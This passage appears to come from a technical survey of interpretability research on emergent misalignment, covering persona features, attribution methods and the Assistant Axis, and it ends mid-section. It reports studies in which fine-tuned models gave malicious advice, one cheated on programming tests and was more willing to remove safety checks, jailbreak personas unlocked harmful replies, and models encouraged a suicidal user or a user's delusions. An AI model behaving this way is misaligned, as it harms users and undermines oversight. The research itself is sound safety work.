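Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found in *Steering LLMs?* that better names can make a feature's effects more predictable. They based the names on posts from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, which users label with tags such as "baseball", instead of on each feature's strongest examples. They matched a feature to a tag if it was active on a large enough share of the tokens in posts with that tag and rarely reached that share in other posts. They then clamped the features in Gemma 2 9B and checked whether the model wrote about the matching topics.

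They scored the replies with AxBench, a steering benchmark on which SAE features had previously performed worse than simple methods. An AI judge gives each reply 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the user's instruction, and for including the intended concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/\text{fluency} + 1/\text{instruction} + 1/\text{concept}}$$

Category scores of 2, 1 and 2 give an overall score of 1.5, but a zero in any category makes the overall score zero. A clamp that inserts the right topic but stops the model from answering the question therefore scores zero.

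With the new names, the SAE features scored close to LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights, but still below asking the model to include the concept. At first, Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only features that seemed likely to affect the output. Dropping this filter made little difference, so in their tests the texts that activated a feature predicted its effect surprisingly well.

The features weren't typical, however. The method kept only the 50 best matches and chose the clamp strength separately for each one. Randomly chosen features with their existing names performed about as poorly as in the earlier benchmark results. A few features with clear names and strong effects, like those in the Claude 3 Sonnet study, are therefore weak evidence about the millions of others in an SAE.

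Jørgensen and Hansen point out that prompting has an unfair advantage over feature steering, because developers train models to follow instructions. They describe steering as "controlled damage" that is less useful in products but valuable for research, where researchers can use it to test whether a feature causes what its name suggests. Prompting also more closely resembles how behavior arises in normal use, since the text can change many features together without forcing any of them outside its natural range.

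## Features that rise when fine-tuning makes a model broadly misaligned

Fine-tuning can raise features by changing the model's weights, and those changes remain for every later reply, whereas clamping affects a model only while a researcher holds the feature in place. The best-studied case is emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad data makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of insecure code and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

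*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a control experiment in which Betley and colleagues presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The apparent intent behind the code therefore seems to matter more than the code itself. The misaligned model still behaved normally most of the time. About 20% of its answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, and 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

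Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training on bad advice has a similar effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, the model trained on incorrect car advice gave suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct answers did not have this effect. They measured misalignment as the percentage of replies to 44 test prompts that another model classified as showing an intent to harm or control people or as promoting illegal or unethical acts.

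### How OpenAI found the features

Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. They chose the base model because they suspected that the concepts behind emergent misalignment had formed before any chat training. They then ran the chat model on the test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and calculated how much each feature's average activation had changed:

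$$\Delta_i = \text{mean}_{\text{after}}(f_i) - \text{mean}_{\text{before}}(f_i)$$

They averaged this change over nine misaligned models and kept the 1,000 features that rose most. Eight of the models were trained on obviously incorrect advice and one on insecure code.

A feature can rise without contributing to the bad behavior, so the researchers steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features, adding a vector 0.4 times as long as a typical activation. They took the 40 features that produced the most misalignment, tried 15 strengths for each, and chose the highest strength at which no more than 10% of replies were incoherent. They kept the ten features with the strongest effects under this limit. Subtracting these features from misaligned models also reduced misalignment.

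Steering that stays within the limit on incoherence can still push a feature outside its natural range. OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), calls steering a "blunt instrument" compared with fine-tuning, which can change a model more subtly.

The researchers ranked the features by how much they had risen. The final ten ranked 10, 31, 55, 89, 249, 269, 274, 340, 401 and 573, so none of the nine features that rose most is among them.

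Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar mismatch in four open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They picked 126 features that had shifted during training on bad advice and whose descriptions seemed relevant. Only 25 caused misalignment when added to an aligned model, and the size of a feature's shift did not predict its steering effect. Picking the feature that shifted most would therefore probably yield one with little influence on the behavior.

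### The toxic persona feature

Feature 10, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, had the strongest effect on misalignment. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a Nazi fighter pilot joking about shooting at crowds. In chat data, it is most active on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, especially those that ask the model to play an unrestricted character. When one such prompt is compared with an ordinary request, the feature's peak activation is higher on the jailbreak 96% of the time.

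Adding the feature's direction to the original GPT-4o produced replies in the style of a cartoonish villain. When the prompt asked for one wish, the steered model's reply was to control the lives of all people. Subtracting the direction from misaligned models improved their behavior, almost completely suppressing misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but less so in the one trained on bad legal advice.

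In the main set of fine-tuned models, the rise in this feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Its average activation on a single test prompt was usually enough to tell them apart. The researchers had selected their features partly by how much they rose in nine of the misaligned models, which makes the separation less surprising. The result also doesn't show that the feature would identify misaligned models produced in other ways.

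The feature's early rise is harder to attribute to selection. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples in different proportions, keeping the total at 6,000. The feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the examples were incorrect, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Measured misalignment first appeared at 25% incorrect examples for health advice and 75% for code.

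The feature also rose in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests. This model scored 0% on the main measure of misalignment, but was more deceptive than a comparison model and more willing to remove safety checks. The feature can therefore rise when a model behaves badly in ways the main test misses. In the 5% case, harmful replies may have become more likely but stayed too rare to appear in the test, or the feature may have risen without yet affecting behavior.

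A further experiment suggests why fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens this feature. Adding the feature's direction to the original model reduced the model's prediction error on every incorrect-advice dataset and increased it on almost all the correct-advice datasets. Strengthening the feature therefore helps the model imitate bad advice, and training favors changes that reduce prediction error. If the feature also influences answers on other subjects, those answers will change too.

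### Other features and other kinds of harm

The other nine features in the final set also steer GPT-4o toward misalignment, so the toxic persona is hard to treat as the sole cause. The table lists all ten features.

| Rank by rise | Feature | What it responds to most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Toxic persona | Toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships |
| 31 | Sarcasm and satire | A sarcastic tone in reported speech |
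| 55 | Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic fan fiction and comic dialogue |
| 89 | Sarcastic advice | Satire that recommends unethical or reckless schemes |
| 249 | Understatement | Fiction that plays down important events |
| 269 | Scathing review | Snide, negative reviews |
| 274 | Conflict in fiction | Fan fiction about popular franchises |
| 340 | "What not to do" | Sarcastic reversals of common sense |
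| 401 | Miscellaneous fiction | Narrative text from mixed genres |
| 573 | First-person narrative | Reflective prose and dialogue |

Steering with the toxic persona feature makes the model recommend more illegal acts but doesn't make it less accurate, while steering with the sarcasm and satire feature can make it give false answers. Among the fine-tuned models, those trained on insecure code more often express a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often give users harmful recommendations. Wang and colleagues compared each model's rates of several kinds of misbehavior with the rates that each feature produced, and no model's rates matched those of any single feature.

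Combinations of features predict the behavior somewhat better than single features do. Training on obviously incorrect advice tends to raise two features, one for sarcasm and satire and one for sarcasm in fiction, and the resulting models give more absurd answers. Training on subtly incorrect advice tends to raise the understatement feature instead. The researchers regard this as suggestive evidence that different features control different behaviors, but say they understand the connection only to a limited extent.

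The ten features that can steer the model may not be independent causes. Their directions are more alike than those of random features, particularly among the features related to sarcasm, and they rose together in response to the same training. But their effects differ, so one number can't describe everything that changed.

Models can also give replies that count as misaligned when the toxic persona feature is not very active. Wang and colleagues found this in several GPT-4o models fine-tuned on human-written answers and code, some of it faulty and some correct. These models were also incoherent more often. One model trained on harmless Python functions had a misalignment score of 2%. When asked how to keep a neighbor off the lawn, it suggested a polite request, a sign, and urinating on the lawn every morning "to assert dominance."

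The researchers think this is a different effect from emergent misalignment. Some of the replies are borderline nonsense, and among models with low incoherence, misalignment was below 1%. But these are harmful replies from a model trained on harmless data, so they may resemble accidental failures more closely than the bank robbery does.

Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice. They measured how fine-tuning changed the average activation just before each reply, then compared the direction of that change with the directions of 131,072 SAE features. From the 200 closest matches in each model, they chose ten that seemed relevant to misalignment, including features for villains, manipulation and sarcasm. Setting all ten to zero at one layer significantly reduced misalignment but did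 not eliminate it.

Each feature accounts for only a small part of the change. The highest cosine between any chosen feature and the overall change was 0.141, so that feature's direction accounts for about 2% of the change's squared length. If the ten Llama features were perpendicular, they would together account for about 11%. Much of the remainder may be unrelated to misalignment, since the models also learned to write medical answers. The chosen Llama features also rose surprisingly far in a model trained on good advice.

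Vetter and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing each misaligned model with one trained on good advice from the same field. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a single feature made 62% of replies misaligned, while fine-tuning made at most 35% misaligned. But in Qwen and Gemma 2, subtracting the features that caused the most misalignment did not reliably cure the fine-tuned models, so fine-tuning must be able to cause misalignment without relying mainly on those features.

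### Helpful-assistant features that fall

Fine-tuning on bad advice also weakens some features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* applies the 2025 method to the 1,000 features that weakened most, strengthening them in misaligned models to see whether normal behavior would return. Many of the ten most effective features respond to answers, explanations or advice, such as supportive advice from peers.

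The feature that fell most also restored good behavior best. It is most active on the marker that opens each of the assistant's turns, and the web pages that activate it most are instructional texts with a tone like ChatGPT's. Strengthening this "assistant persona" feature reduced both misalignment and incoherence to below 1% in all the misaligned models. Every other feature that restored good behavior increased incoherence.

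Many of the features that best repaired misaligned models caused only limited misalignment when the researchers subtracted them from the original model. The toxic persona feature and similar ones could both cause and repair misalignment. OpenAI therefore describes the features that rise as drivers of misalignment and the ones that fall as protective.

Vetter and colleagues also found protective features in the open models. In Llama, strengthening a feature for statements about the assistant's role lowered the misalignment rate after training on bad medical data from 22.9% to 1.7%. In Gemma 2, strengthening a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty lowered it from 27.5% to 1.3%.

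These features help prevent harmful replies, much like the refusal direction. A harmful reply could therefore result from strong activation of features that promote harm, weak activation of features that prevent it, or moderate changes in both. Restoring the preventive features can stop harmful replies even if their weakening was not the original cause, so a successful repair is weak evidence about what went wrong.

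### Rank-one adapters and shared directions

Although many features change, the change in the weights that moves them can be very simple. Wang and colleagues describe two related studies from 2025. In one, Turner and colleagues fine-tuned models using adapters, which are small trainable additions to a model's frozen weights. The smallest was a rank-one adapter on a single weight matrix $W$. For an input $x$, it changes the matrix's output from $Wx$ to

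$$Wx + (a \cdot x)\, b$$

where training sets the vectors $a$ and $b$. The adapter always pushes along the same direction $b$, and the input determines only how far. For example, if $a$ is (0.5, 0.5, 0), $b$ is (1, 0, 2) and $x$ is (2, 1, 4), then $a \cdot x$ is 1.5 and the adapter adds (1.5, 0, 3).

Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with adapters this small. Everything that fine-tuning changed in such a model depends on a single number at each token, although later layers can turn that number into changes in thousands of features. The number is therefore a very clear common cause of those changes. But it exists because the researchers let training change so little, and larger fine-tuning runs may not work the same way.

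In the other study, Soligo and colleagues subtracted a misaligned model's average activation on aligned replies from its average on misaligned ones. Adding the resulting direction to an aligned model made it misaligned, and ablating it made many different misaligned models behave better. They also found separate directions for particular kinds of misalignment. In a model fine-tuned with several rank-one adapters, different adapters seemed to specialize in different kinds of harm.

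The general direction is compatible with the long list of SAE features because the number of causes depends on what counts as a component, as it did with the 100 attention heads discussed earlier.

Nadaf's preprint reports that a small set of such directions exists before any harmful fine-tuning. He ran Qwen2.5-14B on identical replies under two different system prompts, one describing a reckless speaker and the other a cautious one. The differences in activation defined the directions, which together form a "persona subspace." When he injected this subspace into the model without fine-tuning it, up to 45.4% of replies were misaligned.

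Removing the subspace throughout fine-tuning lowered misalignment from 27.7% to 0%, while removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left it at 27.5%. The random subspace may have contained much less of the model's normal activity, so this control is weaker than it looks. The intervention also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice it was being trained on, so it may have removed the model's ability to represent a bad character at all.

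When Nadaf removed the subspace only after fine-tuning, misalignment fell by just 36%. The model seems to need these directions to become misaligned during training, but most of its misaligned replies afterward don't depend on them. Nadaf acknowledges that a weaker intervention could also explain part of the difference.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, studied attention heads instead of directions. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, one each on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. For each copy, they found the five heads, out of 368, that moved the original model's activations furthest toward misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. On ten test prompts, each copy's five heads together reproduced about 22% of the full shift for the medical model, 48% for the financial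 one and 52% for the sports one.

They then replaced the output of those heads with what the original model's heads would have produced.

| Training data | Misaligned replies | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

A few heads matter much more than the rest, but no model became fully aligned, and the medical model kept more than half its misalignment. The test used only nine prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The pattern in these models lies between one dominant component and a shift spread evenly across all components.

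### Blocking features during training

If a few features were the only route to emergent misalignment, holding them at their normal levels during training should prevent it permanently. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B. Using a search similar to the one at OpenAI, they chose 20 features at layer 20 that controlled misalignment in a model trained on bad financial advice. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy with an extra penalty:

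$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \left[\, \sum_{k \in K^+} \mathrm{ReLU}(z_k - z_k^0)^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-} \mathrm{ReLU}(z_k^0 - z_k)^2 \right]$$

Here $z_k$ is a feature's activation in the model during training and $z_k^0$ is its activation in the original model on the same text. $K^+$ contains the features that rise with misalignment and $K^-$ the ones that fall. Suppose a feature in $K^+$ has an activation of 2 in the original model. If training raises it to 3, the penalty is 1 before multiplying by $\lambda$. If training lowers it to 1.5, there is no penalty.

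Without the penalty, 40% of replies to a separate set of test prompts were misaligned. A $\lambda$ of 1,000 reduced this to 21%, and a $\lambda$ of 100,000 reduced it to 2.8% but made 12% of replies incoherent. The same 20 features also worked when the researchers trained on other kinds of bad data. With $\lambda$ at 13,000, misalignment fell by an average of 93% across six subjects. Incoherence rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the models' tendency to give the narrow bad advice fell by only about 4%.

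Penalizing random features, or those that had shifted most, had a smaller effect or no effect. The selected features are therefore a major way this training causes misalignment.

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs, or passes through the data, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties on the 20 blocked features. It also returned when they froze the layers after layer 20, which kept those layers from learning to get around the penalty. Misalignment disappeared when they replaced layer 20's activations with the original model's as each new token was generated. The harmful signal must therefore have been present by layer 20, outside the 20 blocked features.

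A new search at that layer found other features that could steer the model toward misalignment. Blocking these along with the original 20 kept misalignment lower during long training. A small set of features can account for most of the misalignment after one epoch, but further training can produce the same behavior through other features.

### Sustained shifts and single replies

All these experiments measure changes that persist across many replies. The toxic persona feature is more active in a misaligned model on almost any test prompt, whether or not the reply is harmful. It can therefore help explain why one model gives more harmful replies than another, but not why the same model gives a harmful reply one time and a harmless one the next. Even in the most misaligned model that Vetter and colleagues trained, only 35% of replies counted as misaligned.

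A constant shift can produce occasional failures through sampling alone. In the earlier example, "Sorry" led "Sure" by 7 logit points, and about 1 reply in 1,100 opened with "Sure". If fine-tuning reduced that lead to 1.4 points on every prompt, about 20% of replies would open with "Sure". A harmful and a harmless reply to the same prompt could then start from identical activations.

Emergent misalignment shows that a common cause can shift many features at once and greatly increase the rate of harm. When a deployed model's weights are fixed, a new training update can't explain why one reply fails. But the prompt or the text generated so far could temporarily shift the same features, as jailbreaks that assign the model a character do with the toxic persona feature. These comparisons between models don't show whether ordinary prompts ever raise that feature enough to cause harm.

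Ranking features by their average rise also makes it easy to miss a rare, large jump. Suppose one feature rises from 1 to 1.5 in every reply, while another is normally zero but reaches 50 in one reply out of 10,000. The first feature's average rises by 0.5 and the second's by only 0.005, so the second ranks far lower even if it causes a harmful reply every time it activates. To find the second feature, a researcher would have to start with the harmful reply and compare its activations with those from ordinary replies to the same prompt.

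## What is active when a model misbehaves without being steered

To explain a particular harmful reply, researchers have to start with one that the model gave without intervention and work back to the activations behind it. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes a method developed at OpenAI that does this by comparing a bad reply with a good reply to the same prompt.

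### Attribution on pairs of replies

OpenAI's earlier method needed a well-behaved version of the model for comparison, which isn't always available. Dupre la Tour and Mossing's newer method finds candidate features using only the misbehaving model. They sampled several replies to the same prompt, paired a bad one with a good one, and estimated how much each SAE feature had pushed the model toward the bad one.

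They measure how likely a reply is by its loss $L$, the negative logarithm of its probability. If a feature helped cause a reply, moving the feature back to its average level should make the reply less likely and increase the loss. Testing this directly would take a separate run of the model for each feature, and their SAEs typically have about 2 million. They therefore estimate the increase from the gradient $g_t$, which describes how the loss changes as the activation $a_t$ at token $t$ changes:

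$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

Here $d_i$ is the feature's direction and $\bar a$ is the average activation over many prompts. The formula multiplies the slope of the loss along $d_i$ by the activation's deviation from $\bar a$, then reverses the sign. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average the result over the tokens of the prompt, subtract the same quantity for the good reply, and average the difference over many pairs.

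The table applies the formula to four made-up features at one token.

| Feature | Deviation from average | Slope for bad reply | Slope for good reply | Attribution for bad reply | Attribution for good reply | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 2 | −0.4 | 2.4 |
| B | 0 | −3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| D | −2 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 1.2 |

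Feature A is unusually active and makes the bad reply more likely. According to the estimate, returning it to its average would divide the odds of the bad reply, relative to the good one, by $e^{2.4}$, or about 11. Feature B would be the most effective to steer, but it is at its average level, so it contributed nothing. Feature C makes both replies more likely by the same amount, as a feature for the prompt's language might, so its effect cancels in the subtraction.

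Feature D normally helps prevent the bad reply but is weaker than usual, and the formula counts this as a contribution to the bad reply. The method can therefore detect weakened safeguards as well as strengthened harmful features.

### What could cause a reply and what did

Dupre la Tour and Mossing distinguish between features that could cause a reply and features that did. A feature with a large gradient would make the reply much more likely if a researcher increased it. Attribution also depends on how active the feature was on the prompt, so they consider it a better estimate of what caused the reply. In the table, B has the largest gradient and A the largest attribution. Clamping experiments, like gradients, show only which features could cause a reply.

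The distinction also affects which replies are worth studying. Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend computing attribution on replies sampled from the model. A researcher could write a harmful reply by hand and still get a ranking of features, but the model might never have given that reply.

Even with sampled replies, this method can't explain why the model gave a bad reply on one attempt and a good one on another. Both replies follow the same prompt, and a transformer's activations at the prompt don't depend on what it writes afterward. The deviations from average are therefore identical for both replies, and only the slopes differ. Random sampling after the prompt determined which reply the model gave.

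The prompt might still have pushed one feature far from its average, making a bad reply much more likely on every attempt. Attribution can help find such a feature, which would explain why the prompt was risky, but a full explanation of the reply also has to include chance.

### Where the estimate breaks down

The formula is accurate only if the slope stays roughly constant between the activation's actual value and its average. Dupre la Tour and Mossing mention the flat part of a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, as a case where the estimate is poor. Suppose a feature with projection $x$ adds this amount to the log-probability of a reply:

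$$\frac{5}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

If the projection is usually 0 but is 6 on this prompt, returning it to 0 would lower the log-probability by about 2.5. But the slope at 6 is almost zero, so the formula gives a drop of only 0.07. Integrated gradients, one of the refinements they suggest, corrects this error by averaging the slope over the path from 0 to 6.

This error matters especially when researchers are looking for a single large jump in a component's value. A component with an extreme value is more likely to be on a flat part of the curve, where the basic formula underestimates its effect. A low attribution is therefore weak evidence that an extreme component has little effect, unless researchers also reset that component and measure the result.

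### OpenAI's two cases

Dupre la Tour and Mossing studied a model that had become broadly misaligned after OpenAI fine-tuned it on inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned replies and kept the 100 features with the largest attribution differences. Many of these features seemed related to misalignment. For example, the vocabulary words whose vectors most resembled the features' directions included "outrage", "murdering", "fraudulent" and "immoral".

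The researchers then steered with each of the 100 features, subtracting its direction in the misaligned model and adding it in a separate model that showed no misaligned behavior. GPT-5 graded the replies. Many of the features could reduce misalignment in the misaligned model or cause it in the other one.

In the other case, a model sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. The researchers collected 148 pairs of undesirable and appropriate replies, and many of the top 100 features again steered the behavior in both directions. In both cases, the features with the largest attribution differences included more effective ones, and had a larger average effect, than the 100 features whose activation differed most between the misbehaving model and a well-behaved one.

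The same feature had the largest attribution difference in both cases. It is most active on long, emotionally charged political arguments, and the words it promotes include "outrage", "unacceptable" and "revolt". Steering with it made the replies aggressive, often with violent rhetoric, so the researchers called it the "provocative" feature.

Adding the provocative feature also caused more of both behaviors than adding any other feature tested, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The misalignment figure, at least, must be in percentage points, because the model showed no misalignment before steering. In OpenAI's earlier comparison of models before and after fine-tuning, the toxic persona feature had the strongest effect.

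This is better evidence than steering alone, because the attribution ranking used replies the model gave without intervention. But the 53% and 40% figures show what the feature can do when a researcher adds it to another model. To measure its role in the original replies, a researcher could set the feature to its average on the same prompts, sample many new replies, and count how many were still bad. Subtracting the feature is similar, but it may push the feature below its average and suppress bad behavior that had another cause.

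Both models also misbehaved fairly often on the chosen prompts. Dupre la Tour and Mossing could collect pairs of good and bad replies because they used prompts that sometimes led to one and sometimes to the other. If a model gives a bad reply to a prompt once in 100,000 tries, a researcher would need about 100,000 samples to get one pair. Failures that rare might have different causes from the failures in these two cases.

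### How much the leading feature contributes

The published results rank the features but don't give the provocative feature's share of the total attribution. It could have contributed most of the push toward bad replies or only slightly more than the next feature. The largest share and the effective number, which measure how concentrated a sum is, would distinguish these possibilities. The table gives two made-up cases with the same ranking.

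| Top feature | Each of the other 99 | Largest share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 50% | 3.9 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 1.1% | 100 |

The top 100 features also don't account for the whole sum. If the upper case included 10,000 more features that each contributed 0.01, each would be far too weak to attract attention alone, but together they would add 100. The largest share would then fall to 25%, and the effective number would rise to about 16.

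Calculating these numbers would require a small change to the method. The published formula uses the projection on each feature's direction, and SAE directions overlap. If two features have almost the same direction, both get nearly full credit for the same part of the activation, so the attributions don't add up to a meaningful total. Using the SAE's own feature activations $f_i$ avoids this:

$$-g \cdot (a - \bar a) = -\sum_i (g \cdot d_i)(f_i - \bar f_i) \;-\; g \cdot (\epsilon - \bar\epsilon)$$

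The bars mark averages, and $\epsilon$ is the SAE's reconstruction error. The left side is the estimated effect of returning the whole activation to its average, and the terms on the right add up to it exactly. Including the error term would also show how much of the activation's contribution to the bad reply the SAE's features don't capture.

Calculating the two numbers separately for each pair would also be important, because an average can hide a large contribution that occurs in only a few pairs. Across 35 pairs, a feature that contributes 35 in one pair and nothing in the others has the same average as one that contributes 1 in every pair.

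The steering results indirectly suggest that more than one feature could cause the behavior, since many of the top 100 could change it. But those features may rise and fall together because of a shared upstream cause, in which case a high effective number would not mean many independent causes.

In one small model in the 2024 refusal study, a manipulated prompt lowered the contributions of eight attention heads to the refusal direction at the same time. This suggests that attention heads can change in a coordinated way, from a common cause.

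### Drift along the Assistant Axis

If one variable moves many components at once, researchers may be able to see it change before a model misbehaves. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for such a variable in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a ghost and a jester, and answer the same 240 questions under five system prompts per character. They then took the model's average activation for its normal replies and subtracted the average for replies in which it fully played a character. The resulting direction is the Assistant Axis, and a high projection on it means that the model is behaving as the usual helpful assistant.

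To see whether models drift along this axis without steering, the researchers simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects: coding, writing, emotional problems, and the nature of AI. Another language model played the user, and the model under study received no system prompt. The researchers repeated the experiment with three different models as the user.

The projection generally stayed within the assistant's usual range during coding and writing conversations, but fell much lower during therapy-like and philosophical ones. Messages in which users disclosed emotional vulnerability or pressed the model to reflect on its own nature tended to lower it, while requests for practical advice or well-defined tasks kept it high.

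A numerical summary of the meaning of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis during its next reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how much that position had changed since the previous reply. In these conversations, drift therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just said than on where the model was before, which makes the text of the conversation a plausible common cause.

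Lu and colleagues tested separately whether low projections make harmful replies more likely. They created 2,750 opening turns by combining the 275 characters with 10 unrelated questions, then followed each opening with each of 440 harmful questions. The projection during the opening turn correlated with the share of harmful replies in the next turn at 0.39 to 0.52, so position on the axis explains 15% to 27% of the variation in that share.

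Models very rarely gave harmful replies near the assistant end, and didn't always give them far from it. For example, the angel and demon characters were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies. A low projection therefore seems to make harmful replies possible, while other parts of the activation determine whether they occur.

The test also used instructions to play a character, which are stronger than the ordinary messages in the simulated conversations. Individual conversations provide some evidence that natural drift can be harmful too. In one, a simulated user in emotional distress became attached to Llama, whose projection fell slowly over many turns. When the user alluded to suicide, Llama encouraged the idea instead of recognizing an emergency. In another, Qwen at first answered cautiously when asked whether it was conscious, but it ended up calling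 the user, whose family was worried, "a pioneer of the new kind of mind".

In a third conversation, a prompt told Qwen to act as a broker of insider information. Its projection began low, and it consistently gave unethical advice. After several requests for ordinary explanations, the projection returned to the assistant's range, and Qwen refused the next harmful request in half the attempts. Qwen's willingness to help with harmful requests changed along with its projection, but the changing conversation could have affected both.

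These are selected examples, and the conversations are simulated, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. None of the three models is a frontier model, and the researchers turned off Qwen's reasoning mode. They suggest repeating the experiment with human users.

Emotional states might also affect many components at once. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) is about how a model's representations of emotions affect its behavior. Luo Lab, a Stanford research group, comments that the experiments support a kind of psychiatric monitoring and intervention for language models. However, monitoring and intervention provide different evidence. If steering a model toward an emotion makes it attempt blackmail or cheat on a task, then the emotion could cause that behavior. To show that the emotion did cause it in an unsteered model, researchers would also need to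 measure the emotion's representation in unsteered runs and compare harmful runs with harmless runs of the same test.

### Capping a component at its natural range

Lu and colleagues tested the role of the Assistant Axis by preventing the projection from falling too low. Their method, activation capping, changes an activation $h$ only if its projection on the axis $v$ is below a chosen threshold $\tau$:

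$$h' = h - v\,\min(v \cdot h - \tau,\; 0)$$

For example, let $v$ be (0.6, 0.8, 0) and $\tau$ be 1.5. The activation (2, 1, 4) has a projection of 2, so capping leaves it unchanged. The activation (0.5, 0, 4) has a projection of 0.3, so capping adds 1.2 times $v$ and produces (1.22, 0.96, 4), which has a projection of 1.5.

Clamping a feature to ten times its maximum shows only that an extreme value can cause harm. Capping is applied to a model that is already misbehaving, and it returns one component to a value it often takes. If the harm depended on that component being extreme, capping should stop it. The table compares what each intervention would do under the three possible explanations of a harmful reply.

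| Cause of the harmful reply | Clamping one component far outside its range | Capping that component at its natural range |
|---|---|---|
| That component was extreme | Can cause harm | Prevents the harm |
| Many components had shifted slightly | Can cause harm | Changes little, because the component was already within its range |
| A common cause had shifted many components | Can cause harm | Prevents the harm only if most of the effect passes through that component |

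Clamping can give the same result in all three cases, so it can't distinguish them. Capping also avoids putting the model in a state with one enormous component, so general damage is less likely to explain the result.

Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 prompts that tell a model to play a character likely to help with a harmful request. Without capping, the three models gave harmful replies between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time. Capping reduced harmful replies from Qwen and Llama by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of general abilities. Anthropic's summary of the study gives the reduction as roughly 50%.

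A 60% reduction would still leave a harmful-reply rate of roughly 26% to 35%, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the researchers asked the harmful questions without the character prompts. So a large part of the prompts' effect seems to depend on the Assistant Axis, while another large part seems to work in some other way. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that one extreme component causes all the harm.

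Capping also worked in the individual conversations. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with the cap, Llama responded to the distressed user's messages as signs of a serious problem, and Qwen stopped encouraging the other user's delusions. In the insider-information conversation, Qwen still accepted its role but refused harmful requests or suggested ethical alternatives.

Lu and colleagues set the capping threshold at approximately the average projection for normal assistant replies, although Anthropic describes capping as intervening only when activations leave their normal range. If normal replies are spread evenly around their average, about half of them fall below the threshold, and capping changes them too. Some of the reduction in harm could therefore come from making the model more assistant-like than usual, rather than from correcting an extreme value. A threshold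 that only 1% of normal replies fall below would test the idea of a single extreme component more strictly.

The researchers also chose the threshold and layers partly by how much they reduced harmful replies to these prompts, so the 60% figure may be somewhat optimistic for new prompts. They found they had to cap several neighboring layers at once: 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. One explanation is that later layers keep pushing the projection down after an earlier correction, as they might if they were all responding to the same text.

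Like ablation, capping a direction can't show how the projection got its value. In the toy model, capping the total refusal projection would correct the total whether the cause was one large shortfall in attention or a hundred tiny ones spread across components.

Capping each component's contribution separately would distinguish one large deviation in an attention output from small deviations across a hundred components. Separate caps would bring the attention output back into its normal range but leave the hundred components unchanged, because each is already within its own range. If harmful replies continued under separate caps but stopped when a researcher capped the total contribution, many small deviations would be responsible, though they could still have a common cause.

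## Estimating how often rare harmful outputs occur

Most of the behavior described so far is common once a researcher has induced it by steering, fine-tuning or a role-play prompt. Rare outputs are harder to study because a model might write a million replies before producing a harmful one. Several research groups have tried to estimate the probability of such outputs without waiting for them to appear, and some of their methods use the model's activations.

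### Rare tokens in small models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied transformers with one, two and four layers. They tried to estimate how often each model would output a particular token when given random inputs from each of eight distributions. The models always output the token with the highest logit, so all the randomness came from the input. To check the estimates, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs and used the results as reference probabilities.

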